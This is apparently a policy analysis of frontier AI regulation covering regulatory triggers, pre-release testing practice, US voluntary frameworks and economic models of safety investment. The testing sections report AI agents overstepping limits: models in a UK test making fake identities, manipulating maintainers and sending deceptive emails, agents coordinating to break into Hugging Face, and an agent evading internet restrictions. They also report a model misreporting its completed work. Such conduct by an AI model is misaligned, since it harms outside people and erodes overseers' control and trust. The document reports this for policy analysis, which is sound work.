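Falling computing prices affect these two floors very differently. If Nvidia's H100 chips run at half their top speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the training run costs $112 million, which is above New York's old floor. At $1.50 an hour, it costs $84 million, which is below the floor. The amount of computing needed to reach a cost floor therefore rises automatically as hardware improves. This keeps the rule closer to the frontier, but it could also exempt a model that is as dangerous as those the rule used to cover.

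A revenue floor reflects whether a company can afford to comply more than it reflects the model itself. It could leave out a start-up that raises $3 billion from investors and trains one of the most capable models in the world before it has much to sell. In California, the start-up would have lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but would not need to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. The full duties would begin only after its sales had grown, by which time many people might be using the model.

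A developer must meet both conditions, so the law also exempts a rich company that keeps its models below 10^26 operations. Requiring both probably makes little difference to most universities and charities, because few can afford a training run that large and the compute threshold already exempts the rest.

### Covering the company instead

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, the duties depend on the company. Their sample wording uses a figure of $1 billion, which they offer only as an illustration. The figure can be research spending in the previous calendar year or planned spending in the current one. A carmaker's spending on self-driving software probably would not count, because their definition covers only spending aimed at building models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

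The main attraction of the entity-based rule is that nobody has to decide what a model is. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adapt their models, and a model-based rule has to define when the result counts as a new model. Under the entity-based rule, a company could report at regular intervals which new abilities it had found in any of its models and how it had tested for them. These reports would cover o1-mini and a system made of a hundred small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the approach to the rules for banks and insurers, whose products change quickly.

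The approach is less suited to approving products before release. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation needs an identifiable thing to approve, and that in the drug industry this is the molecule even more than the firm. An official who can block a release has to know what counts as a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could also disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. But the company would make this prediction itself, and if it had tested very little, it could honestly say that it expected neither. Companies would therefore regain some of the incentive not to test.

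A company might also split its research among several subsidiaries so that each spends less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, probably correctly, that banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

The dollar figure could still become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for July to September 2026 were almost $10 billion. Even if only a quarter of that went to research, Anthropic would have passed the annual trigger in five or six weeks. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, so the same trigger might well not have covered it then, although it was already one of the leading developers.

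The table applies three triggers to some awkward cases.

| Case | EU threshold with designation | California's compute and revenue test | $1 billion company trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's small reasoning model, below 10^25 | Only if the Commission designates it | No | Yes |
| A start-up's model above 10^26, with little revenue | Yes | Lighter duties only | Only if the start-up spends enough |
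| A small company's cheap but dangerous model | Only if the Commission designates it | No | No |
| A large company's harmless general-purpose model | If above 10^25, unless the company rebuts the presumption | If above 10^26 and the company earns enough | Yes, if it spends enough |

The large company with a harmless model is the easier problem, because the tests would be mostly wasted but would leave nobody much worse off. For example, a retailer might spend $1.2 billion a year on research for a general assistant that remains far behind the frontier. Required tests costing $5 million would take about 0.4% of that budget, and the law could allow shorter tests for a model that is plainly weaker than ones already on sale.

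The small company is much harder to deal with. Suppose it has 30 employees, downloads a capable model and trains it further on virology papers. Such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so the company would spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule could miss such developers if dangerous abilities spread, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. They also mention strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but think these would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

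By late April 2026, according to Sexton, Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to their latest models because the models were so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. If open models remain six or seven months behind, anyone will be able to download one with similar skills by around the end of 2026.

A company trigger would therefore work better if officials could also designate individual models, as the Commission can. They would still have to notice the small company's model before the company published the weights.

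## How frontier models are tested in practice and what the rules changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google meet nearly every trigger that lawmakers have tried or proposed, and all three tested their models for severe dangers before any law required it.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Like other large developers, it publishes its major models with a system card, a document that describes the tests and safeguards. The first group of tests checks whether the model has abilities that could cause severe harm, and OpenAI compares the results with thresholds in its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first model to cross the "critical" threshold for hacking, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself. It scored 100% on ExploitBench,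 a test of that skill.

A second group of tests checks the safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of wording or staging a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. OpenAI had its own staff and outsiders try to jailbreak Astra, and fixed weaknesses they found. OpenAI reports that Astra is much harder to jailbreak than its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, even over long sessions.

Because of these results, the public version of Astra will not build proof-of-concept exploits, which are working programs that demonstrate a security flaw. OpenAI also added internal safeguards, since its policy calls for them on a "critical" model during development as well as at release. It now encrypts saved copies of the model, isolates the model more strictly and monitors everything it does inside the company, including its written reasoning.

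OpenAI also added a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests how well a model does what people want and which the model must pass before staff can start using it. No American law in force requires this. California requires only a summary of any risk assessment the developer has made of its internal use. OpenAI runs the tests itself and could drop them next year. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do such tests.

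Anthropic handles dangerous abilities by releasing one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the form for general use, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's successor automatically sends many of the questions its safeguards flag to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and researchers with legitimate work can apply for looser limits. For both companies, then, a worrying test usually leads to a restricted release and much more rarely to a cancelled one.

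### The time and access that outsiders get

An outside tester with a week can run questions prepared in advance, while one with several months can also design new tests for the model and try to draw out abilities it does not show at first. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time for some staff and outside groups to a few days, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR, a non-profit evaluator, received o3 three weeks before OpenAI released it that month.

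Europe's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most risks, and the US voluntary framework reportedly allows the government up to 30 days, or about 21 business days. Both periods are longer than METR had with o3 and much shorter than testers had with GPT-4.

The UK's AI Security Institute gets early access to models by agreement with the companies. In July 2026 it had unusual freedom in testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and switched off important classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous hacking requests. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, manipulated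 software maintainers there and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate failures.

A month earlier, Anthropic had published its own automated assessment, which found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to an older model, Opus 4.8. Both findings could be right, because an average over many staged situations can be low even if the model behaves badly in a long hacking task with the filters off. The public learned about that behaviour because an outside tester had the access to look for it.

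The finding also matters for later models, because developers reuse their assessments. In late July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the new model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 itself and found no new concerning alignment properties. But Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. A mistake about the earlier model can carry over to Opus 5, as it can between products under the FDA's shortcut for medical devices.

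Testing can itself do damage. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test because an outside firm, Irregular, had set up the test environment wrongly. At OpenAI, agents evaluating an unreleased model in May had trouble with their assigned security tasks and began leaving one another notes in an internal software store. They went on to share partial exploits, divide up the work, and eventually break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before, and that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Requiring more tests without addressing how companies isolate them could cause more of these accidents.

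Government institutes also struggle to keep their testers. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp has advised the EU and the UK on testing, told Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that several times, British officials he was working with had left at short notice for jobs at OpenAI. People also move into government. Of the contributors to the guide to California's law by Ziosi and colleagues, one now works for the state office that receives developers' incident reports, one for Anthropic and one, Dean Ball, for OpenAI. Ball also co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models.

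### From promises to duties

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration (Crowell, 2023), including internal and external testing before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Neither set of promises included a penalty for breaking them.

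Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the White House. The average was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest score at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have got zero, though the public would have had no way to check that it had kept its promise.

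Some companies released models first and reported on them later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies, found in July 2025 that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as biological terrorism.

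Europe's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, between the index's July and December editions, so comparing the two gives a rough before-and-after picture. OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C. Anthropic stayed at C+, and Meta and xAI stayed at D. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai rose from F to D. The institute campaigns for strict regulation and its panel grades more than testing, so a change of a third of a grade is weak evidence. Still, if European law were the main cause, Meta and xAI would probably have improved more than DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have less to lose in Europe.

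By contrast, average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions between those years, so part of the fall may be because they were harder. Developers also send much of the information Europe requires to the AI Office in confidence, so a public index would not include it.

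Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks California law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use this law in February, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated as a high hacking risk, without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act independently over long periods. Under the promises of 2023, this would have been an argument about OpenAI's reputation. The framework's wording now matters legally, so outsiders have a reason to read it closely, but the company also has a reason to keep it vague.

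California's law hasn't closed every gap in reporting. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 that did not cover the more powerful Pro version. The law requires a report for a new or substantially modified model, and a developer could argue that a version that only uses more computing power for each answer is neither.

Ziosi and colleagues call on California to strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models. Until it does, the state can learn what developers tested but not whether the tests were good. According to Axios, the EU requires several independent checks and ties each test to a particular threat, such as a biological weapon, while the United States relies mostly on standards that companies set for themselves.

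### Washington's voluntary arrangement

Congress has not passed a law on frontier testing, so federal testing depends on presidential action and company promises. Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government run limited tests. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that more companies agreed in May 2026 to share models with the government before release, and that officials were not blocking releases.

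President Trump signed an order on 2 June that made this more systematic. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to develop a classified way to measure AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

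The order's trigger is narrow. It would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking. Because the trigger depends on a dangerous ability, it can also tempt developers not to test for that ability. Government benchmarking reduces this problem, but only if the developer submits the model.

On paper, developers can decline to take part. The order describes the framework as voluntary, and one clause states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

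Events over the following weeks cast doubt on that freedom. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic suspended access to both, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed this at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the programme is voluntary "in name only".

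The Center is a frequent critic of the administration, but the public record supports most of its argument. OpenAI said it limited the launch at the government's request, and its main rival had just lost access to the market. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic was being punished, and the Center acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. For a large American developer with a closed model that is very good at hacking, refusing to cooperate now carries a serious risk. No statute sets out what the developer would have to show to get its model approved, or how it could appeal.

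The framework that followed in August is secret. Officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, and the companies agreed to it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, which leaves less room to correct a problem that began in training. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own staff have limited access. If that is accurate, the framework restricts internal use more than any US law in force.

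The framework does not seem to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Smaller companies fear that customers will prefer products the government has reviewed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, also called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Because the framework's text is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether a released model went through the review or how it did. On 9 September, a group of organisations asked the president to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

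### The auditors due by 31 December

The demand for outside auditors comes from a separate document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). It has four parts: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The Queenslander's *Trump signs self-policing AI accord with tech execs* (2026) quotes a passage suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" later.

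Trump called the accord "morally binding", but he announced no means of enforcing it. In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on dates for what the news site Semafor called a "nonbinding accord", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The table uses the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

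| Deadline | What each of the six companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

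These are promises, so a company without an auditor on 1 January will not have broken the law. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the company must have any minimum standards for them to audit.

Under the accord, the auditor should assess whether a company's controls and monitoring are "operating as intended". This has the same weakness as the compliance audit in Illinois, because the auditor need not ask what the models can do. The accord also allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, and a company that hired METR, for example, might get real tests of its models. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other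 questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The auditing pledge is therefore much more voluntary than the sharing of models. Although the government has shown that it can get a model off the market, it has not shown that it would do so because a company lacked an auditor. But all six companies have publicly given the same dates, so a company that misses one will be easy to spot. The pledge also comes about a year before Illinois starts to require audits.

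### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October.

According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. It was otherwise better, particularly at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a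 model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview. GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" than earlier models, so OpenAI may have trained it to persist, with some of the overstepping as a side effect.

This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release. The tests found a specific fault, OpenAI had a standard to compare it with, and the company gave up a product it was about to sell. It probably lost little by doing so, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

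No law clearly required the decision. California law would have required it only if OpenAI's published framework ruled out the release, and the risks that the law calls catastrophic are far more extreme than misreporting finished work to a customer. Europe's code is more relevant, since it covers loss of human control and forbids releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as unacceptable, and the code would not have kept the model out of the American market. The government's secret review could in theory have raised objections, but Jain explained the decision in terms of OpenAI's own tests and standards.

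OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs in a class action over that break-in cite California's frontier law to argue that the agents' independence is no defence. The week before, the company had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. A programming assistant that misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held GPT-6.1 back even without regulators. A company would have much less commercial reason to hold back a model over a danger that customers never notice, such as skill with viruses.

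### How much of the testing the laws caused

Frontier developers do more safety testing today than in 2023, but comparing the years before and after a law took effect is a poor way to measure what the law did. One problem with this comparison makes the law's effect look larger than it was, and another makes it look smaller.

Some of the testing that looks voluntary may be due to legislation, because companies prepare for laws they expect. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 the next summer. Developers that wrote safety frameworks in those months knew that such frameworks might soon be compulsory, and a good voluntary framework was also an argument against a stricter law. Comparing testing before and after the laws took effect would miss this influence.

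The models also became more dangerous in the same period. Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026, three months after California's law took effect. Astra came out in September, a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers and after a summer of break-ins. OpenAI would have had good reason to isolate and monitor a model like that under any law, so a simple comparison cannot show whether the law or the danger led to the precautions.

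Nobody knows which of these errors is larger. The Chinese grades don't settle it either, because China's own testing standard took effect between the two editions of the index.

The laws are more clearly responsible for activities that companies had no other reason to start. A developer gains nothing commercially by sending California a confidential summary of its internal risks every three months, or by giving the AI Office five random examples from each evaluation. Developers almost certainly do this because of the law, although it is reporting on tests rather than additional testing. The blocking evaluation and the shelving of GPT-6.1 went beyond what American law required, so fear of incidents, lawsuits and lost customers probably influenced those decisions more than the law did.

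The evidence for government pressure is more direct, because OpenAI gave it as the reason when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6. The reported approval came twelve days after that launch. This shows that the White House can delay a release without a statute, but it doesn't show how much testing anyone did during the delay.

The lowest-ranked companies would provide better evidence of whether the rules change testing, since the leaders might test heavily under any law. If a developer that has never reported a serious test for biological weapons starts reporting them when Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and its models have not suddenly become more dangerous, it will be much easier to attribute the change to the law.

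## How each kind of rule changes what companies invest in safety

The leading developers' records cannot show what they would have done without a law. Economists therefore model what each company earns and pays, then change only the rule. The results depend on the assumptions about earnings and payments, and two recent models of the AI supply chain give different answers on whether a rule for uses can make products less safe.

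### Two companies and a safety floor

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between an upstream and a downstream company, such as the developer of a general-purpose model and the supplier of the triage assistant. A regulator first announces a safety floor, the minimum level of safety it demands, for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. After that the upstream company brings the model from zero to a level of safety s₀, and the downstream company brings the product from there to its final level, s₁. Their profits are:

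Upstream profit = δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

Downstream profit = (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here δ is the upstream company's share of the revenue. Customers pay more for a safer product, and r is the revenue each unit of final safety brings in. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. The squares mean that doubling the work quadruples its cost. Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing.

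In the game, a downstream floor represents a use-based rule and an upstream floor represents a model-based one. These floors correspond only loosely to real laws, because each is a fixed number that is not open to dispute, whereas in Europe the triage supplier chooses its own pass mark.

### The example worked by hand

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and that the companies split the revenue equally.

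With no rule, the downstream company earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. The cost per unit of adding more is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, where that cost reaches 0.5. The upstream company has the same earnings and costs per unit, so it also adds 0.25, which brings the final safety to 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 in costs and keeps 0.1875.

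A downstream floor of 0.4 lowers the product's final safety from 0.5 to 0.4. With the floor in place, if the upstream company does no safety work, the downstream company has to reach 0.4 by itself, which costs it 0.16. Its half of the revenue is 0.2, so it still makes 0.04 and stays in the market. The upstream company gets the other 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it would make if it invested in safety. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, because the law makes the product less safe than it would be with no law. Without the floor, the upstream company would make only 0.125 by doing no safety work, because the downstream company would add only 0.25.

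A downstream floor of 0.6 raises final safety to 0.6. But if the upstream company invested nothing in safety, the downstream company would pay 0.36 to earn 0.3, so it would drop out. The upstream company therefore invests just enough to prevent this. The downstream company can add at most the square root of 0.3, about 0.55, without making a loss, so the upstream company supplies the remaining 0.05. The upstream company earns a profit of about 0.297, and the downstream company breaks even.

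If the law instead sets an upstream floor of 0.4, the upstream company invests exactly that much, because it would rather stop at 0.25. The downstream company still chooses to add 0.25, bringing the product's safety to 0.65. Compared with having no rule, the upstream company loses a little and the downstream company gains.

With floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream, each company adds 0.5, pays 0.25 and receives 0.5. Safety doubles and both companies are richer.

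| Rule | Upstream safety | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream floor of 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Downstream floor of 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Upstream floor of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

### Why companies might want a floor

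The companies could do the amount of safety work in the last row without a law, but each pays the whole cost of its own work and gets only half of what that work brings in. A single company that owned both businesses would choose these levels, 0.5 and 1. Two separate companies could promise each other to do the same, but the upstream company can foresee that once it has done its part, the downstream company would make more by stopping early.

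Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, which makes a promise credible by removing the chance to break it. They prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, a pair of floors slightly above what the companies do now makes both better off. They suggest this may be one reason some companies openly call for regulation. That is possible, but a company can also want rules because they burden its competitors, and the game doesn't include competitors.

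A floor on one company cannot do all of this. In the example, an upstream floor above about 0.68 would drive the upstream company out of business, so an upstream rule alone can't raise the product's final safety much past 0.93. A downstream floor of 1 produces a final safety of 1, but the upstream company then contributes only about 0.29 and takes all the profit. Few small suppliers would enter a market like that.

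### How far the backfiring result reaches

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where both companies share the revenue, some weak downstream floor lowers final safety. The proof does not establish how many floors do so, or by how much. With the numbers above, floors below 0.375 change nothing, floors between 0.375 and 0.5 lower final safety, and higher floors raise it. The harmful range starts lower, at about 0.30, if the upstream company takes 80% of the revenue, and at 0.45 if it takes 20%. Weak floors are therefore more worrying when a powerful developer has small customers.

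They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. The floor backfired in some of these too, again when it was just below the level that the companies reached without a rule and applied mainly to the downstream company.

The worked example holds the revenue share at half, but in the full game the companies agree on the share after learning the floor, which makes backfiring rarer. If they choose the share that gives the largest combined profit, a floor of 0.4 leads them to cut the upstream share to just under 40%. At that share the upstream company earns more by contributing to safety, and final safety stays at 0.5. By the same calculation, only floors between about 0.44 and 0.5 reduce safety. In the paper's own example, with a floor of 0.49, the upstream company's share rises to about 88%, its safety falls from 0.25 to 0.245, and the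 product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, a loss that would hardly matter to a regulator.

Real developers also sell one model to many customers, most of whom no use-based rule covers. Suppose ten identical downstream companies use the same model, and the upstream company's costs are scaled up so that, without a rule, safety is still 0.25 for the model and 0.5 for each finished product. The paper does not work through this case, but its formulas allow it. A floor of 0.4 on one of the ten changes nothing, because the upstream company would lose more from the other nine than it saved by cutting safety. That floor backfires only if it covers more than eight of them. But a floor of 0.49 on just one customer leads the upstream company to cut its own safety to 0.225, which lowers the safety of the nine products outside the law to 0.475. Europe's high-risk rules will probably cover only a small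 share of AI products, so if the game is roughly right, they are more likely to cause a small loss of safety across many products than a large loss in any one.

For a floor to backfire, customers must also be willing to pay for safety. The upstream company in the example does safety work without a law because a safer product earns more, and a floor can only reduce work that the company was already doing. The triage assistant meets this condition because hospitals care whether it misses heart attacks. But no hospital will pay to remove a model's ability to help an amateur make a virus, and if companies would do nothing about that risk without a law, a floor cannot reduce their safety work on it.

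The effect is worse when the downstream company is badly placed to fix the problem. If its safety work costs ten times as much as in the example, the product's safety reaches only 0.275 without a rule, nearly all of it from upstream. A downstream floor of 0.17 then lowers final safety by more than a third, to 0.17. This is probably the situation with a fault that began in a model's training, which a supplier can only patch over.

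### A model with competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more reassuring result about downstream floors. His model has one upstream provider and several downstream companies that compete with one another. Access to the provider's model lowers their production costs but exposes them to accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Accidents become rarer as the companies train on more safety data:

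Accident cost per unit sold = b / (k + n^ρ)^β

In this formula, k is the amount of safety data a downstream company collects for itself, and n is the amount the provider collects for everyone. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for any particular job. The constant b sets how costly accidents are, and β sets how quickly accidents decrease as the amount of data increases.

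The provider first collects its data and then negotiates a fee with each company. After that, the companies collect their own data and compete for customers. Each company has a target for the total, at which one more piece of data would cost as much as it saved, and collects enough to reach it. Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is one half. If the provider collects 900 pieces of data, they count for 30 (the square root of 900), and each company adds 70.

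In this market, a downstream floor of 80 has no effect because the companies' total is already 100. A floor of 120 raises the total to 120, and the provider collects at least as much as before. Tsoy proves that this holds generally in his model, so a downstream floor never reduces anyone's investment.

An upstream floor has little effect. If the law makes the provider collect 2,500 pieces of data instead of 900, its contribution to safety rises from 30 to 50. The downstream companies then cut theirs from 70 to 50, and the products are as safe as before. The provider would have to collect more than 10,000 pieces before the rule made any product safer. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, extra upstream safety reached the customer in full, because each unit of safety earned the same however safe the product already was. Tsoy's companies gain less from each extra piece of data, so they stop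 when the product reaches a target level of safety.

A moderate minimum requirement for upstream safety work can still help in Tsoy's model, because the provider tends to do too little. Suppose $6 million of upstream work would save each of ten customers $1 million. The work is worth $10 million to the industry, but if the provider can recover only half of that in higher fees, it gets $5 million and won't do it. The customers would be willing to cover the missing $1 million together, but each negotiates alone and would rather the others paid. A rule requiring the work, or a subsidy for it, would save the ten companies from each having to do the same work themselves.

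Downstream companies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with a safer product takes customers from its rivals. But competition also reduces the profits that pay for safety, and in some of Tsoy's cases this effect is larger. He also warns that a very strict minimum safety standard could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

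Tsoy limits his model to everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more data, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. His result is therefore good evidence about chatbots that insult customers or misstate a refund policy. It provides very little evidence about viruses, because downstream companies have no market cost they can use to judge how much safety to aim for.

### Why the two models disagree

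Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simple quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues also have the companies agree on payment before the upstream company invests, whereas Tsoy has them agree afterwards. In Tsoy's model, an upstream company that has neglected safety therefore gets a lower fee, because it negotiates with a customer who knows how much work is left to do.

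Neither paper isolates the effect of this timing, but one can do so by putting different contracts into the formulas of Laufer and colleagues, with all constants set to 1 and equal bargaining power. The last three rows of the table show the results. The conclusions that follow are inferences that neither paper draws.

| What the upstream company receives | When they agree on it | Upstream and final safety with no rule | Effect of a weak downstream floor |
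|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the revenue | Before it invests | 0.25 and 0.50 | A floor of 0.4 cuts them to 0 and 0.40 |
| A negotiated share of the revenue | After it invests | About 0.21 and 0.55 | A floor of 0.5 cuts them to about 0.17 and 0.50 |
| A flat fee | Before it invests | 0 and 0.50 | Floors up to 0.5 change nothing |
| A flat fee | After it invests | 0.25 and 0.75 | Floors up to 0.75 change nothing |

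Whether a weak floor backfires depends more on the form of payment than on timing. Weak floors backfire under both kinds of revenue share but not under either kind of flat fee. A downstream company that must hand over part of its revenue stops its safety work early. The floor forces it to continue, and the upstream company takes a share of the proceeds without paying for the work. Under a flat fee, the downstream company keeps everything its own work earns, so it already does more than a weak floor would require.

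An upstream company paid a flat fee does safety work only if the fee is negotiated afterwards. If the fee is agreed in advance, the company earns the same for a careless model as for a careful one, so it has no financial reason to invest in safety. When the fee is negotiated later, a strict downstream floor makes the upstream company do more. A floor of 0.9 raises its own safety from 0.25 to 0.3, because the customer must do expensive safety work and will pay more for a model that reduces it.

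Actual contracts are a mixture. A small supplier typically pays a published price each time its product calls the model, and it knows that price before the developer trains the next version. The developer's income then rises with the supplier's sales, somewhat as it would under a revenue share. A large customer can negotiate after seeing the finished model and go elsewhere if the model is poor. It therefore seems most plausible that a rule for uses would backfire when small suppliers depend on one developer. Regulators could test for this by checking whether developers' safety work declines after such a rule takes effect.

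### Liability compared with testing in advance

Both models concern what happens when the law sets a minimum. A conduct rule sets no minimum and relies on companies' fear of paying for harm afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between the two approaches: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

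The second and third of these have a simple form in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company under liability chooses its spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as the company spends more on safety, x. The harm from an accident is h, the company's assets are y, and the chance that victims sue is q. When the company decides how much to spend, it ignores any harm greater than y and multiplies the rest by q.

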